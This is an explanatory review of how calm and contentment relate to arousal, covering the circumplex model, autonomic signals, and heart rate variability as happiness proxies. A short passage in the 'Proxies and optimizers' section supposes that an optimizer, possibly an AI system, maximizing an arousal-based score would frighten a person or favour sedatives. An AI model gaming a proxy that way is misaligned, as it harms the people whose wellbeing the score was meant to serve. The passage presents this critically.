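# Calm, Contentment and Happiness Measures Based on Arousal

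## What calm and contentment are, and what a happiness proxy measures

Calm, contentment, serenity and relaxation are pleasant states in which a person feels quiet rather than stirred up. Psychologists call them low-arousal positive states, as opposed to high-arousal ones such as excitement, enthusiasm and elation. This difference makes happiness hard to measure from physical signs such as pulse and sweating, which usually rise when people get excited but usually do not when they are content.

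Suppose a woman sits in her garden after a Saturday lunch with her family, wanting nothing in particular and feeling content. Her pulse is not far above its resting rate. That evening she goes to a football match, her team scores late, and her heart races. If asked that night, she may well say that both moments were happy, or that the garden was the better one. If her happiness were scored by heart rate alone, the match would score higher than the garden, and a moment when a car nearly hit her on the way home might even score highest of all.

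### Valence, arousal and the circle of feelings

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or quiet it is. Felt arousal is how stirred up a person says she feels, while bodily arousal is what her heart, sweat glands and muscles are doing. The two don't always change together. Felt arousal also differs from intensity, since someone can feel quiet and deeply content. When researchers in the 1990s compared how activated people felt with how strong their pleasure or displeasure was, the two correlated at only about 0.2 on average.

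The best-known map of feelings uses only these two dimensions. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges feelings around a circle, with similar ones close together and opposites facing each other. If the circle is read as a compass, pleasantness increases from west to east and felt arousal from south to north. Pleasure (*happy*) is in the east, excitement (*excited*) in the north-east, and arousal that is neither clearly pleasant nor unpleasant in the north. *Tense* is just past north, towards distress (*frustrated*) in the north-west. Misery (*miserable*) is in the west, depression (*gloomy*) in the south-west, and sleepiness (*tired*) in the south. Contentment (*calm*, *serene*) is in the south-east.

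Russell tested the map in four ways, mostly with students at the University of British Columbia. Thirty-six of them sorted 28 words for feelings under the eight headings and then arranged the headings in a ring. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted, and most of the rest came close. Another 34, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into piles by similarity, and a scaling procedure used the piles to place the words on a plane. He made a third layout from ratings of how pleasant and how aroused each word sounded. The three layouts matched closely, each accounting for about 95 per cent of the variance in the others.

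Those three tests concern what people think the words mean. In the last test, which concerns feelings, 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described them so far that day. The same 28 words (with two near-synonyms swapped in) again formed a circle, with *calm* in the pleasant, quiet quarter. But two dimensions now accounted for only 46 per cent of the variance in the answers, partly because one-word ratings are unreliable. Still, the circle describes emotion words very well but people's feelings less accurately.

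### The argument over whether calm is positive

Russell counts calm as a positive feeling because it lies on the pleasant side of the circle. Five years later, the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen kept the circle but rotated its axes by 45 degrees. *Chapter 5* of an open textbook on emotion explains that they wanted the axes to pass through the densest clusters of words. One axis, positive affect, runs from *excited* in the north-east to *sluggish* in the south-west. The other, negative affect, runs from *distressed* in the north-west to *relaxed* in the south-east. A calm person therefore scores low on negative affect but only in the middle on positive affect, no higher than someone who feels little emotion.

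Each word can be placed on a circle of radius 1 at the angle θ that Russell found for it, measured anticlockwise from due east. Its pleasantness is then cos θ and its felt arousal is sin θ. Watson and Tellegen's positive affect is cos(θ − 45°), which equals (cos θ + sin θ)/√2, so it weights pleasantness and arousal equally.

| Word | Angle | Pleasantness | Felt arousal | Positive affect (Watson and Tellegen) |
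|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| Sleepy | 271.9° | 0.03 | −1.00 | −0.68 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.95 |
| Alarmed | 96.5° | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Calm is slightly more pleasant than excitement here, but its positive affect is close to zero because its pleasantness and low arousal cancel out. Felt arousal alone is a worse proxy, since it ranks *alarmed* above *excited* and *sad* above *calm*. These figures are idealised, because they use angles from the sorting task and treat every word as sitting exactly on the rim, although some did not. Felt arousal does no better in the self-report study, where *sad* moved closer to the horizontal axis, widening its lead over *calm* on arousal.

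In *There is no happiness in positive affect*, LaRowe and colleagues (2024) collect Watson and Tellegen's reasons for defining positive affect this way. In 1985, the pair described words like *calm* and *relaxed* as signs of "a relative absence of affective involvement". By 1999, Watson and his co-authors saw the two axes as two biological systems of activation, with the low end of each representing the system at rest, and they proposed the names positive activation and negative activation. This is a reasonable approach for studying those systems, but in the same article they counted calm among the pleasant feelings and called the pleasant–unpleasant dimension essential to any full understanding of mood.

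No one in this dispute denies that calm feels good, but they disagree about whether feeling good is enough to make it "positive affect". Russell had already pointed out that rotating the axes gives a complementary description of the same circle, and he was right about the geometry. The label causes the harm, because readers naturally take "positive affect" to mean pleasant feeling in general, and so do many researchers. LaRowe and colleagues reviewed 135 articles from 14 prominent psychology journals and found that 57 relied on Watson and Tellegen's model, either by citing it or by using a questionnaire derived from it. In 30 of the 57, there were signs that the researchers took positive affect to cover all pleasant feelings, or negative affect all unpleasant ones. A stricter count, which allowed researchers to include feelings of neutral arousal such as plain pleasure, still found 17. None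 of the articles used the clearer names introduced in 1999.

The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In *What are 'positive' affect and emotion?*, Shiota, Sauter and Desmet (2021) separate three meanings that researchers sometimes conflate: pleasant feelings, the motivation to approach something, and emotions brought on by opportunities and rewards. Calm is pleasant but involves little motivation to approach anything, so a measure that equates "positive" with approach can leave it out too.

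### Contentment, tranquillity, relief and cheer

The south-east of the circle holds more than one feeling. McManus, Nakamura and Siegel (2024), in *Hiding in plain sight*, reviewed 226 papers that compare quiet and activated pleasant states. *Calm* was the most common word for the quiet states, appearing in 114 papers. From the words researchers had used, they proposed three subtypes. Calm is a steady state in which a person is moving neither towards anything nor away from anything. Satisfaction comes after a person gets something they wanted or needed. Relief comes after a threat or pain has gone. In the Saturday example, the woman was satisfied at the end of lunch, calm an hour later and relieved once the car had missed her. The subtypes come from vocabulary rather than an experiment, but they do capture a real difference in how the states come about.

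Contentment is close to satisfaction but also includes the sense that what one has is enough. A team of psychologists tried to show in six studies that it is a distinct emotion. In the first, 614 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged how similar pairs of emotions were by sliding two circles over each other. The 29 emotions made 406 pairs. Contentment clustered with serenity, relief, calm, peace and tranquillity, while happiness clustered with joy, pride, triumph and amusement.

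Next, 580 workers rated contentment, relief, happiness and joy on scales from −5 to 5. For activation, contentment averaged −1.8 and relief −1.2, against 2.0 for happiness and 2.6 for joy. Contentment also had less to do with wanting to acquire more (1.1, against 2.5 for happiness). The raters thought contentment less pleasant than happiness, 3.0 against 4.2, so even a perfect measure of pleasantness might rank a content afternoon below a joyful one. In the third study, 41 people wrote short stories about times when they had felt each of the four emotions, and two coders guessed the emotion in each story without seeing the emotion words. Both guessed right for 76 per cent of the contentment stories but only 29 per cent of the happiness stories, which suggests that "happiness" is the vaguer term.

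The remaining studies looked at well-being. In two surveys, of 227 and 245 people, a general tendency to feel content was associated with life satisfaction and self-acceptance, even after the researchers controlled for other positive emotions such as joy, love and pride. The added contribution was sometimes small. For example, including contentment raised the explained variance in self-acceptance from 30 to 32 per cent. In another study, 300 students were randomly assigned to write about a personal experience of contentment, pride or joy. Those who wrote about contentment then rated their satisfaction with life at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 after pride and 4.4 after joy. This is the only causal evidence in the set, and its weakness is that recalling a time when life felt complete is very close to rehearsing the answer to a question about life satisfaction. All the participants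 were in the United States, and people elsewhere may distinguish contentment from happiness differently.

Tranquillity and contentment lie in practically the same spot on the circle, so their positions cannot tell them apart, but they have different causes. *The Association Between Contentment and Depressive Symptoms* (Yan, Eckland and Berenbaum, 2026) describes contentment as a response to a sense of completeness and links it to mastering things and feeling competent. Tranquillity is being at peace whether or not one has reached any goal, and it goes with spiritual activities and a predictable life. Cheer, by contrast, is a high-arousal state that goes with extraversion and company. The six studies, however, describe contentment as not depending on how things actually turn out, which fits badly with a strong link to mastery.

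Yan and colleagues tested whether contentment, tranquillity and cheerfulness relate differently to depressive symptoms in three samples: 27,947 mostly older Americans interviewed at four-year intervals, 782 adults who kept a diary for eight days, and 278 students who kept one for a week. At any given time, people who felt less content, less tranquil or less cheerful had more depressive symptoms, and the three links were about equally strong. Only low contentment predicted more symptoms later, both over four years and from one day to the next. These effects were small (standardised coefficients of −0.05 and −0.06) and did not appear among the students. In the two larger samples, a single word represented each emotion. This is modest evidence that a measure combining all pleasant feelings loses information.

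### Other ways of being quiet

Boredom, sleepiness and numbness are also low in arousal, but none of them is contentment. Boredom is on the unpleasant side of Russell's circle, and in the pair-rating study it fell into a small neutral group with sympathy rather than the calm cluster. Sleepiness is almost exactly at the bottom of the circle, at 272°, and is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. A sleepy person may also be content, but being sleepy is not enough to make her content.

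Numbness is also different because it is a lack of feeling, and none of the 28 words describes it. The nearest thing that clinicians study is a reduced ability to feel pleasure, which is common in depression. A numb person and a serene one may sit equally still, but they differ in valence, which an observer cannot determine from stillness alone.

Much of bodily arousal depends on the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, glands and gut without conscious control and has two branches. Sympathetic activity broadly readies the body for effort: the heart beats faster and harder, and the palms sweat. Parasympathetic activity dominates at rest, when it slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve, and helps digestion. Both branches can be active at once, as they tend to be in disgust. Neither branch's activity tracks how pleasant an experience is. A late goal by one's own team and a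 near miss with a car both raise sympathetic activity, and parasympathetic activity can dominate during a contented afternoon, a dull one, or deep sleep.

### Proxies and optimizers

A happiness proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of happiness, which is hard to observe directly. Examples include heart rate, skin conductance (how well the skin carries a current, which rises with sweating), brain signals, and questionnaire answers. Whoever picks a proxy also decides, knowingly or not, which part of the circle counts most.

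An optimizer is any person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions to raise a given score. A poor proxy does limited harm when a researcher only records it, because a low score for the afternoon in the garden changes nobody's life. An optimizer would act on that score. Someone planning the woman's Saturdays to maximise her heart rate would drop the lunch and buy more match tickets, or could frighten her to the same effect.

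Reversing the score does not fix it. On the angles above, an optimizer that rewarded low felt arousal would rank a sleepy woman above a calm one, and a sedative might score higher than any lunch. We therefore need to find out how much of what is good in people's lives is missed when others measure happiness by activation, and whether anyone can build a measure that captures both the calm of the garden and the excitement of the match without ranking one way of living above the other.

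## What the body does during contentment

To measure contentment from the body, researchers need signals such as pulse, sweat and blood pressure. The two branches of the autonomic nervous system affect these signals in different ways, so a low reading can have several causes. Contentment is also hard to detect because experiments usually measure a feeling by how much it changes these signals from their resting levels, and contentment hardly changes them.

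### Four bodily signals

Emotion researchers report heart rate more often than any other signal. Both branches of the autonomic nervous system control it. Without input from either, the heart's natural pacemaker would fire about 100 times a minute. In a resting adult, the vagus nerve slows it to between 60 and 80, and sympathetic nerves can push it far above 100. If a person's pulse drops by five beats a minute, researchers can't tell from pulse alone whether the vagus is slowing the heart more or the sympathetic nerves are driving it less.

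Skin conductance depends only on sympathetic nerves, because the parasympathetic branch does not supply the sweat glands of the palms and fingers. Researchers measure both its level, which drifts over minutes, and the short peaks that follow a noise, a surprise or effort. It is a fairly specific sign of sympathetic activity, though a warm room or hand movements can also raise it.

The pre-ejection period is the time, roughly a tenth of a second, between the electrical signal that sets off a heartbeat and the moment the heart's main pumping chamber starts to push blood into the aorta. Researchers time it with electrodes on the neck and chest. When sympathetic nerves stimulate the heart muscle, it contracts more forcefully and the interval gets shorter, so a longer pre-ejection period points to less sympathetic drive. The vagus nerve has little effect on it, but posture affects it by changing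 how much blood fills the heart before each beat.

Blood pressure combines several things at once:

mean blood pressure ≈ heart rate × blood pumped per beat × resistance of the blood vessels

Blood pressure depends on heart rate, the volume of blood pumped per beat, and the resistance of the blood vessels. Sympathetic nerves influence all three, while the vagus nerve mainly influences heart rate. Blood pressure is hard to interpret because different changes in these three can raise it. For example, fear and anger both usually raise blood pressure, but vascular resistance tends to fall in fear and rise in anger.

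These signals need not agree with one another. *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) explains that each organ has its own nerve pathways, which the brain can engage separately, although physiologists once thought the sympathetic branch fired as a single unit. In happiness, according to Kreibig, the heart speeds up because vagal activity falls, and the palms sweat more because sympathetic activity there rises, yet sympathetic drive to the heart muscle seems to fall. Treating "bodily arousal" as one quantity averages over differences like these.

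### How an experiment turns a feeling into a number

Film clips are the commonest way of producing emotions in this research. A typical session runs like this. A volunteer sits in a chair with sensors on her fingers and chest. She rests for a few minutes while the equipment records a baseline. She then watches a neutral film, perhaps of shapes drifting across a screen, and after that a film chosen to produce one emotion. She rates how she felt. The researcher averages each signal over part of the film, most often 30 or 60 seconds, and subtracts the average from the neutral film, or from the resting period if there was no neutral film. The result is a difference score:

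difference score = average during the emotion film − average during the comparison period

Suppose the volunteer's heart beats 70 times a minute at rest, 69 during the neutral film, 77 during the last minutes of a football match, and 68 during a film of waves on a beach, which she rates as deeply calming. Her difference score relative to the neutral film is +8 for the match and −1 for the waves. As a proxy for happiness, the score would rank the waves slightly below the neutral film.

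Subtracting a baseline makes sense because resting heart rates vary a great deal from person to person, and without a baseline a fit volunteer would look calm whatever she felt. But it also defines a bodily response as a departure from sitting quietly. A contented person's heart and sweat glands behave much as they do when she is sitting quietly, so whatever her body does to support the feeling was probably also happening during the baseline, and the subtraction removes it.

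A score near zero is also hard to distinguish from no effect. If difference scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 4 beats per minute, a researcher needs roughly (2.8 × 4 ÷ effect)² participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting an effect of 8 beats takes only a handful of people, but detecting an effect of 1 beat takes about 125. A laboratory that tests 40 people could therefore easily detect excitement and miss contentment, even if both feelings were real and equally strong.

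The comparison period can also distort the results. A neutral film may be mildly soothing, in which case the researcher is subtracting one quiet, pleasant state from another. If the baseline is instead an initial rest, volunteers may start out nervous and settle over the next ten minutes whatever they watch, so almost any gentle film will seem to lower their heart rate. Kreibig recorded only the direction of each change, not its size, because the size depends on the baseline and researchers chose their baselines in very different ways.

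### A pattern of withdrawal

Her review covers 134 publications in which researchers produced emotions in healthy people and recorded their bodily signals. For each emotion, she counted how many studies reported a rise, a fall or no change. She called a direction typical if most studies, and at least three, reported it. Every study counted equally, however many people took part.

Her contentment category includes studies of pleasure, serenity, calmness, peacefulness and relaxation, so it comes closer to low-arousal positive states in general than to contentment alone. The studies used nature films, music, memories of contented moments, or imagined scenes such as a wood fire or an evening with a book. She concluded that contentment lowers sympathetic activity in the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands, mildly increases vagal control of the heart, and closely resembles the body's relaxation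 response.

Her discussion of contentment cites 13 studies. Sorting them by signal shows how much evidence there is for each part of that conclusion.

| Signal during contentment | Studies reporting a fall | No change | Studies reporting a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Skin conductance level | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-ejection period (a rise means less sympathetic drive) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

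The evidence for a slower heart is reasonable. The evidence on skin conductance only just meets the three-study rule, and the evidence on blood pressure and the pre-ejection period does not. The only study to find a longer pre-ejection period, which used relaxing imagery, also found the only rises in heart rate and blood pressure, so its results were inconsistent. Breathing was slower in two studies and faster in three. Results on heart rate variability, the usual sign of vagal control, were also mixed, so the "mild vagal activation" in Kreibig's summary has weak support. She wrote that further studies would have to resolve the inconsistencies.

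Looking at a screen probably doesn't explain all of the slowing of the heart during contentment, because only three of the seven studies that found it used films or pictures. The others used music, a memory, imagery or an instruction to produce the feeling. Viewing may still have some effect, since material related to anticipated pleasure, such as food or erotic pictures, usually slowed the heart in the review when people looked at it and sped it up when they imagined it. Five studies recorded heart rate in both happiness and contentment. In four of them, the heart either sped up in happiness and slowed or stayed level in contentment, or stayed level in happiness and slowed in contentment. In the fifth, which used pictures, it slowed in both. These comparisons are the best evidence in the review that the two states differ in the body, because each study measured both states in the same laboratory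 with the same equipment.

Contentment shares its quiet bodily pattern with some unpleasant states. Of the states Kreibig reviewed, skin conductance fell only in contentment, relief, and two overlapping forms of sadness, one felt without crying and the other after a loss that has already happened. The heart also slowed in both forms of sadness, and carbon dioxide in the breath rose in contentment and in sadness after a loss. Studies evoked sadness after a loss with film scenes such as a mother at her daughter's funeral and the death of Bambi's mother. Kreibig suggests that sweating accompanies preparation for action, and that in all four states there is nothing left to do because the loss cannot be undone, the danger has passed, or the person already has what she wanted. If so, skin conductance indicates whether people are preparing to act, but reveals little about whether they are glad not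 to need to.

### The search for bodily signatures

Counting how many studies found an increase or a decrease can exaggerate an effect, because seven studies out of ten may find that the heart slows, but only by one beat per minute. A meta-analysis avoids this by converting each result into an effect size, which expresses the change relative to how much people vary, and averaging the effect sizes.

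Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) later did this for pleasant feelings in *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, combining 686 effect sizes from 120 articles with 6,546 participants in total. They covered 11 emotions: amusement, attachment love, awe, contentment, craving, excitement, gratitude, joy, nurturant love, pride and sexual desire. When they analyzed each signal separately, they found that positive emotions produced either no increase in autonomic activity or weak and highly variable increases. They advised readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses for later research to test.

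The conclusion covers excitement as well as contentment, which complicates the comparison between the garden and the match. A heart-rate score should be higher for the match, but the laboratory evidence that pleasant excitement reliably raises bodily arousal is weaker than common sense suggests. This may be partly because a film clip in a quiet room is less exciting than a late goal in a full stadium. Another reason is that the evidence is spread thinly. Divided equally, 686 effect sizes would give each emotion about 62, and those would still have to be split between heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance and other signals. A few studies per signal are enough to reveal a large, consistent effect, but not to establish a small fall during contentment.

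Each signal changes only weakly on average, but the signals together could still form a recognisable pattern. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether they do. Some think every episode of an emotion such as anger shares a bodily pattern that sets it apart from other emotions. Others think the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do, and that anger has no single pattern because angry people may shout, cry, freeze or laugh.

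Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested the two views on 202 laboratory studies. Average effects rose for 59.4 per cent of the bodily measures across emotion categories, so emotions did tend to increase bodily activity. But the patterns did not clearly separate one emotion from another, even in an analysis designed to find combinations of signals. Results also varied between studies of the same emotion. For 54 per cent of the effects, chance differences between samples could not explain at least 30 per cent of the variation. Whether researchers had used films or imagery explained little of this variation, and correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the effects smaller.

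One of the team's senior members was Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading defender of the second view. In *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, an online note to her book on emotion, she counts four large meta-analyses in two decades, none of which found a consistent and specific fingerprint for any emotion. But the same results allow different readings. Barrett cites a meta-analysis from 2000 as finding no distinct fingerprints, while Kreibig, discussing what appears to be the same work, credits it with some reliable differences between emotions. Kreibig also notes that it included five negative emotions and only one positive one, happiness, so it could not have distinguished contentment from joy.

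The best experimental evidence that positive emotions do have distinct bodily profiles comes from *Feeling good* (2011). The same participants viewed sets of pictures chosen to produce anticipatory enthusiasm, attachment love, nurturant love, amusement and awe, plus a neutral set, while their sympathetic and vagal activity was recorded. The paper reported that the emotions produced different bodily profiles. Differences between people could not explain this result, since everyone saw every set, but differences between the pictures might. Pictures that inspire awe and pictures that make people laugh also differ in visual content and in how viewers breathe while looking at them. Four of the five emotions were among the 11 that Behnke and colleagues later pooled, with weak and variable results for single signals. The experiment did not test contentment, so it gives no evidence that contentment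 has a profile of its own.

If Barrett and her colleagues are right, the search for a contentment signature has a further problem, because almost everyone in these experiments sits still. A person can also be content while she kneads dough, walks home or carries a sleeping child upstairs, and her pulse will then depend on how hard she is working. The resemblance between contentment and rest may therefore come partly from the fact that participants are seated. A person's heart-rate score would be higher when she strolled round her garden than when she sat in it, even if she felt exactly the same.

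### Recovery from stress

Every comparison so far starts from rest, when a quiet feeling like contentment can change the body only a little. The undoing hypothesis instead concerns recovery from stress, and proposes that positive emotions help undo the sympathetic arousal left over from negative ones. If so, contentment may have a physical effect on how fast the heart and blood vessels settle down.

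The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and her colleagues published the best-known test in 2000. They made 170 people anxious by having them prepare a speech at short notice, which raised their cardiovascular readings. Each person then watched a film meant to produce contentment, amusement, sadness or no particular emotion, and the researchers timed how long the readings took to return to baseline. People who watched the contentment or amusement film recovered faster than those who watched the neutral or sad one. Another 185 people watched the same films without the stress beforehand. From that comparison, the team concluded that the effect of the pleasant films depended on there being some arousal to undo, and that the films did not simply replace one bodily state with another.

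This is a clever way around the baseline problem. The neutral film controls for ordinary recovery, since a stressed person will calm down eventually whatever she watches, and the contentment film has to calm her faster than the neutral film does. The measure also matters in daily life, because a feeling that shortened the time people spend with a racing heart would be worth having even if it had no visible effect on someone already calm.

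Later results have been less encouraging. *The undoing effect of positive emotions* (Behnke, Pietruch and colleagues, 2023) combined 72 effect sizes from 16 studies with 1,220 participants, all comparing recovery during a positive emotion with recovery during a neutral condition. In most cases, positive emotions did not speed sympathetic recovery. The exception was a composite index of several cardiovascular measures, on which people recovered faster during positive emotions.

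The exception may arise because single signals are too noisy. If four measures all reflect the same recovery and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the error, so a composite can reveal an effect that each measure alone would miss. But composites also give researchers more freedom to choose which measures to include and how to weight them, and a favourable choice could have produced an effect that isn't there. Large studies that fixed the composite before collecting data would help to decide between these explanations. For now, the undoing effect is possible but unproven. The overall result also pools positive emotions, so it cannot show that calm films work better than funny ones.

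Even if the undoing effect were confirmed, it would not give contentment a bodily signature. It would appear as a faster return to the resting state that contentment already resembles, and a researcher could detect it only by knowing that the person had been stressed. Heart rate, skin conductance, pre-ejection period and blood pressure may well distinguish a frightened person from a contented one. There is no good evidence that they can distinguish a contented person from someone sitting quietly and feeling nothing much, and on Kreibig's evidence they could fail to distinguish a contented person from someone who has just watched a sad film.

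## Heart rate variability as a sign of calm

Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. Researchers who study quiet feelings are interested in it because it tends to rise when the body rests. Contentment can only score low on a measure based on pulse or sweat, but it might score high on one based on HRV. For this to work, HRV would have to rise when a person becomes calm and be higher in people who often feel calm than in people who seldom do, and either could be true without the other.

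### How breathing changes the gap between beats

Heart rate varies even at rest. When a person breathes in, the brain briefly reduces its signals through the vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic system, and the heart speeds up. When the person breathes out, the signals increase again and the heart slows. Physiologists call this respiratory sinus arrhythmia. Sympathetic nerves contribute little to it because they act too slowly to follow each breath. According to *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, the parasympathetic system affects both slow and fast variations in heart rate, while sympathetic effects appear only in the slower ones. Fast variation is therefore a fairly specific sign of vagal activity.

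The usual way to measure fast variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For a series of n intervals between beats, I₁ to Iₙ, in milliseconds:

RMSSD = √[ ((I₂ − I₁)² + (I₃ − I₂)² + … + (Iₙ − Iₙ₋₁)²) ÷ (n − 1) ]

Here is the calculation for two invented hearts, with four intervals each.

| Step | Slow heart | Fast heart |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (ms) | 800, 850, 790, 860 | 600, 610, 595, 605 |
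| Successive differences | 50, −60, 70 | 10, −15, 10 |
| Squared differences | 2,500, 3,600, 4,900 | 100, 225, 100 |
| Mean of the squares | 3,667 | 142 |
| RMSSD | about 61 ms | about 12 ms |

RMSSD compares each interval with its neighbour, so it depends on their order. If the slow heart's intervals came in rising order (790, 800, 850, 860), their spread would be the same but RMSSD would halve, to 30 ms. A gradual drift in heart rate therefore adds little to RMSSD. It adds more to SDNN, another common statistic, which is the standard deviation of the intervals.

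RMSSD also depends partly on heart rate. The slow heart beats about 73 times a minute and the fast one about 100. If the slow heart sped up to 100 and its swings shrank in proportion, its RMSSD would fall from 61 to about 44 ms. About a third of the difference in RMSSD between the two hearts therefore comes from the shorter gaps between beats, so a happiness score that uses both heart rate and HRV partly counts heart rate twice.

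Some researchers instead use high-frequency power, which is the amount of variation that repeats between 0.15 and 0.40 times a second, or at the rate of 9 to 24 breaths a minute. If a deeply relaxed person breathes only six times a minute, her vagal variation falls in the low-frequency band. Researchers have often interpreted a high ratio of low- to high-frequency power as a sign of sympathetic dominance, so they could mistake her slow, calm breathing for stress. RMSSD avoids this problem, although slow, deep breathing can still raise it without any change in feeling.

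### What 36 studies found

*Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability* (Schneider, Rominger and Schwerdtfeger, 2025) is the broadest review of HRV and pleasant feeling. It covers 36 studies with 5,501 participants, found by searching four databases in January 2025. The studies differed too much in design to combine into an average effect, so the review can report the direction of the relation but not its size. The abstract reports that positive affect most often went with higher vagal HRV, and most consistently in studies of resting HRV or of people's general tendency to feel good. The discussion, however, reports no consistent pattern overall, and the review's table lists 12 of the 36 studies as finding no relation.

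The support is patchy even for general tendencies, about which the abstract makes its most confident claims. The table lists eight studies that measured positive affect only as a trait, though the text gives the number as seven. Three found that people with more positive affect had higher HRV, two found no relationship, and two found a curved one, in one case only among women. The eighth tested a training programme. *Is Positive Affect as a Trait Related to Higher Heart Rate Variability* (Sveinsdóttir and Jóhannsdóttir, 2023) reports one of the three favourable studies, in which 54 adults did 66 minutes of puzzles, a mock job interview and a tiring attention test. Those who reported more positive affect over the previous two weeks had higher RMSSD during the tasks, especially towards the end.

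Results for momentary feelings are more contradictory. In daily life, 321 adults had higher RMSSD when their mood was better, but a study of 201 police officers found no relation and one of 26 young adults found the reverse. In the laboratory, children in a better mood before a stressful social task had higher HRV as they prepared for it. Four studies of recovery after stress found no relation.

Part of the trouble is that 21 of the 36 studies used all or some of the PANAS, a questionnaire built on Watson and Tellegen's axes. Its positive scale has no word for calm. Schneider and colleagues also searched only for the phrase "positive affect", and they acknowledge that they probably missed work on happiness and on particular pleasant states. Most of these studies therefore test whether feeling energetic goes with a bodily sign of rest. Finding no such link would hardly be surprising and would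 reveal little about calm.

### Calm and excitement in the same person

A few studies did separate pleasant feelings by arousal. The most informative is *The Manifold Effects of Positive Affect on Heart Rate Variability* (Schwerdtfeger and Gerteis, 2014), which the 2025 review, co-written by Schwerdtfeger, describes in some detail. Schwerdtfeger and Gerteis recorded 117 adults during everyday life and asked about six pleasant feelings, some activated and some quiet. People's RMSSD was higher when they felt calm or relaxed than at their other moments, and lower when they felt activated and pleasant. A measure that combines the two kinds of feeling could therefore show no link with RMSSD, because the opposite effects cancel out.

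In 2011 Lane and colleagues found the same split in the daily lives of 161 patients with long QT syndrome, a disorder in which the heart takes too long to reset electrically after each beat. High-frequency HRV was higher with quiet pleasant feelings and lower with activated ones. The agreement is reassuring because the study used a different HRV measure and a different group of people. But these patients' hearts are unusual, and Lundström, Eliasson and colleagues found in *Holter study of heart rate variability in children and adolescents* (2024) that children with the genetic types LQT1 and LQT2 had less HRV than healthy children as their heart rates rose. It is also unclear how Lane's study measured calm, since Schneider and colleagues list the measure as 16 items from the PANAS without explaining which of them represented calm.

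Hachenberger, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, had 26 young adults wear electrocardiograms for seven days and report their mood several times a day. RMSSD was lower when positive affect was higher. This opposite result fits the pattern better than it first seems to, because the 2025 review classes the feelings they asked about as activated. The relation was strongest in the ten minutes before each mood report and disappeared when the researchers averaged over 30 minutes. If feelings and HRV change together over minutes, a study that averages over an hour may miss the connection.

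Movement and posture are the main reason for caution about all these results. HRV falls when people stand up or exert themselves, and people are more likely to be on their feet when they feel enthusiastic than when they feel calm. Hachenberger and colleagues took body position into account, which makes their result more credible. In *Prolonged Non-metabolic Heart Rate Variability Reduction as a Physiological Marker* (2016), researchers worked out how much each of 32 people's RMSSD normally fell with movement, then looked for falls that movement could not explain. People rated their positive mood lower in hours with these unexplained falls. Ordinary hourly RMSSD was not related to mood.

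Experiments can also avoid this problem, because the researcher assigns the moods. In 2022 Acevedo and colleagues put 238 people, mostly young women, into a calm, excited or neutral mood, and then gave them a painful cold task. RMSSD rose more steeply during the task in both the calm and excited groups than in the neutral group. If high HRV were a sign of calm in particular, RMSSD should have risen less in the excited group than in the calm one. However, the study compared changes from after the mood induction to the painful task, so the comparison cannot show whether HRV was already higher while people felt calm. A group that started lower would also have had more room to rise.

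In one study of 34 adults trying out a tool for treating depression, those whose feelings of relaxation and calm increased more also had larger increases in HRV. In another study, of 93 adults who took a course in compassion, the rise in RMSSD, a measure of HRV, statistically accounted for part of the rise in relaxed feelings. Neither result establishes that calm raises HRV or that higher HRV makes people calmer. If the exercises slowed people's breathing, that alone could have raised HRV, and people could have felt calmer for other reasons.

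*Investigating attentional scope as a novel indicator of emotional state in animals* describes an experiment that put dogs in four conditions, each either pleasant or unpleasant and either exciting or calm. It therefore included an unpleasant quiet state, which most human studies leave out. The dogs' heart rates were lowest in the calm, pleasant condition. SDNN, a measure of heart rate variability, was clearly higher in that condition than in the exciting, pleasant one (p = 0.002). It was also higher than in the calm, unpleasant condition, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

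There is moderate evidence that a person's heart rate variability (HRV) tends to be higher when they are calm than when they are pleasantly excited. Two daily-life studies found this, and it fits what physiologists know about the vagus nerve. There is much less evidence that HRV can distinguish a person's contentment from their boredom, drowsiness or low spirits, because hardly any studies have compared these states.

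### Differences between people

Schwerdtfeger and Gerteis also compared people with one another and found that those who felt more activated pleasure on average had higher RMSSD, even though each person's RMSSD fell at activated moments. People's average calm was unrelated to their RMSSD.

A person who is excited more often can still have a higher average HRV. Suppose a keen runner has an RMSSD of 50 ms when calm and 42 ms when excited, and spends half her day excited. Her unfit neighbour has 30 ms when calm and 25 ms when excited, and is excited for only a tenth of the day. The runner averages 46 ms and the neighbour about 30. Excitement lowers HRV in both women, but the runner's average is higher because fitness makes a bigger difference than mood. Schneider and colleagues warn that patterns within people carry over to differences between people only under conditions that psychological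 data rarely meet.

Studies with large samples have found little relation between people's positive feelings and their HRV. *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being* (Sloan, Schwarz and colleagues, 2016), the largest study in the review, analysed 967 adults from a nationally representative American survey. High-frequency HRV had no significant relation to positive affect or to a range of well-being measures, though people with higher HRV reported less negative affect. This result is hard to dismiss because researchers can reliably detect a correlation as small as 0.09 with 967 people. With 98 people, a common sample size in this field, they can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more. Small studies that report a relation are therefore likely to exaggerate it.

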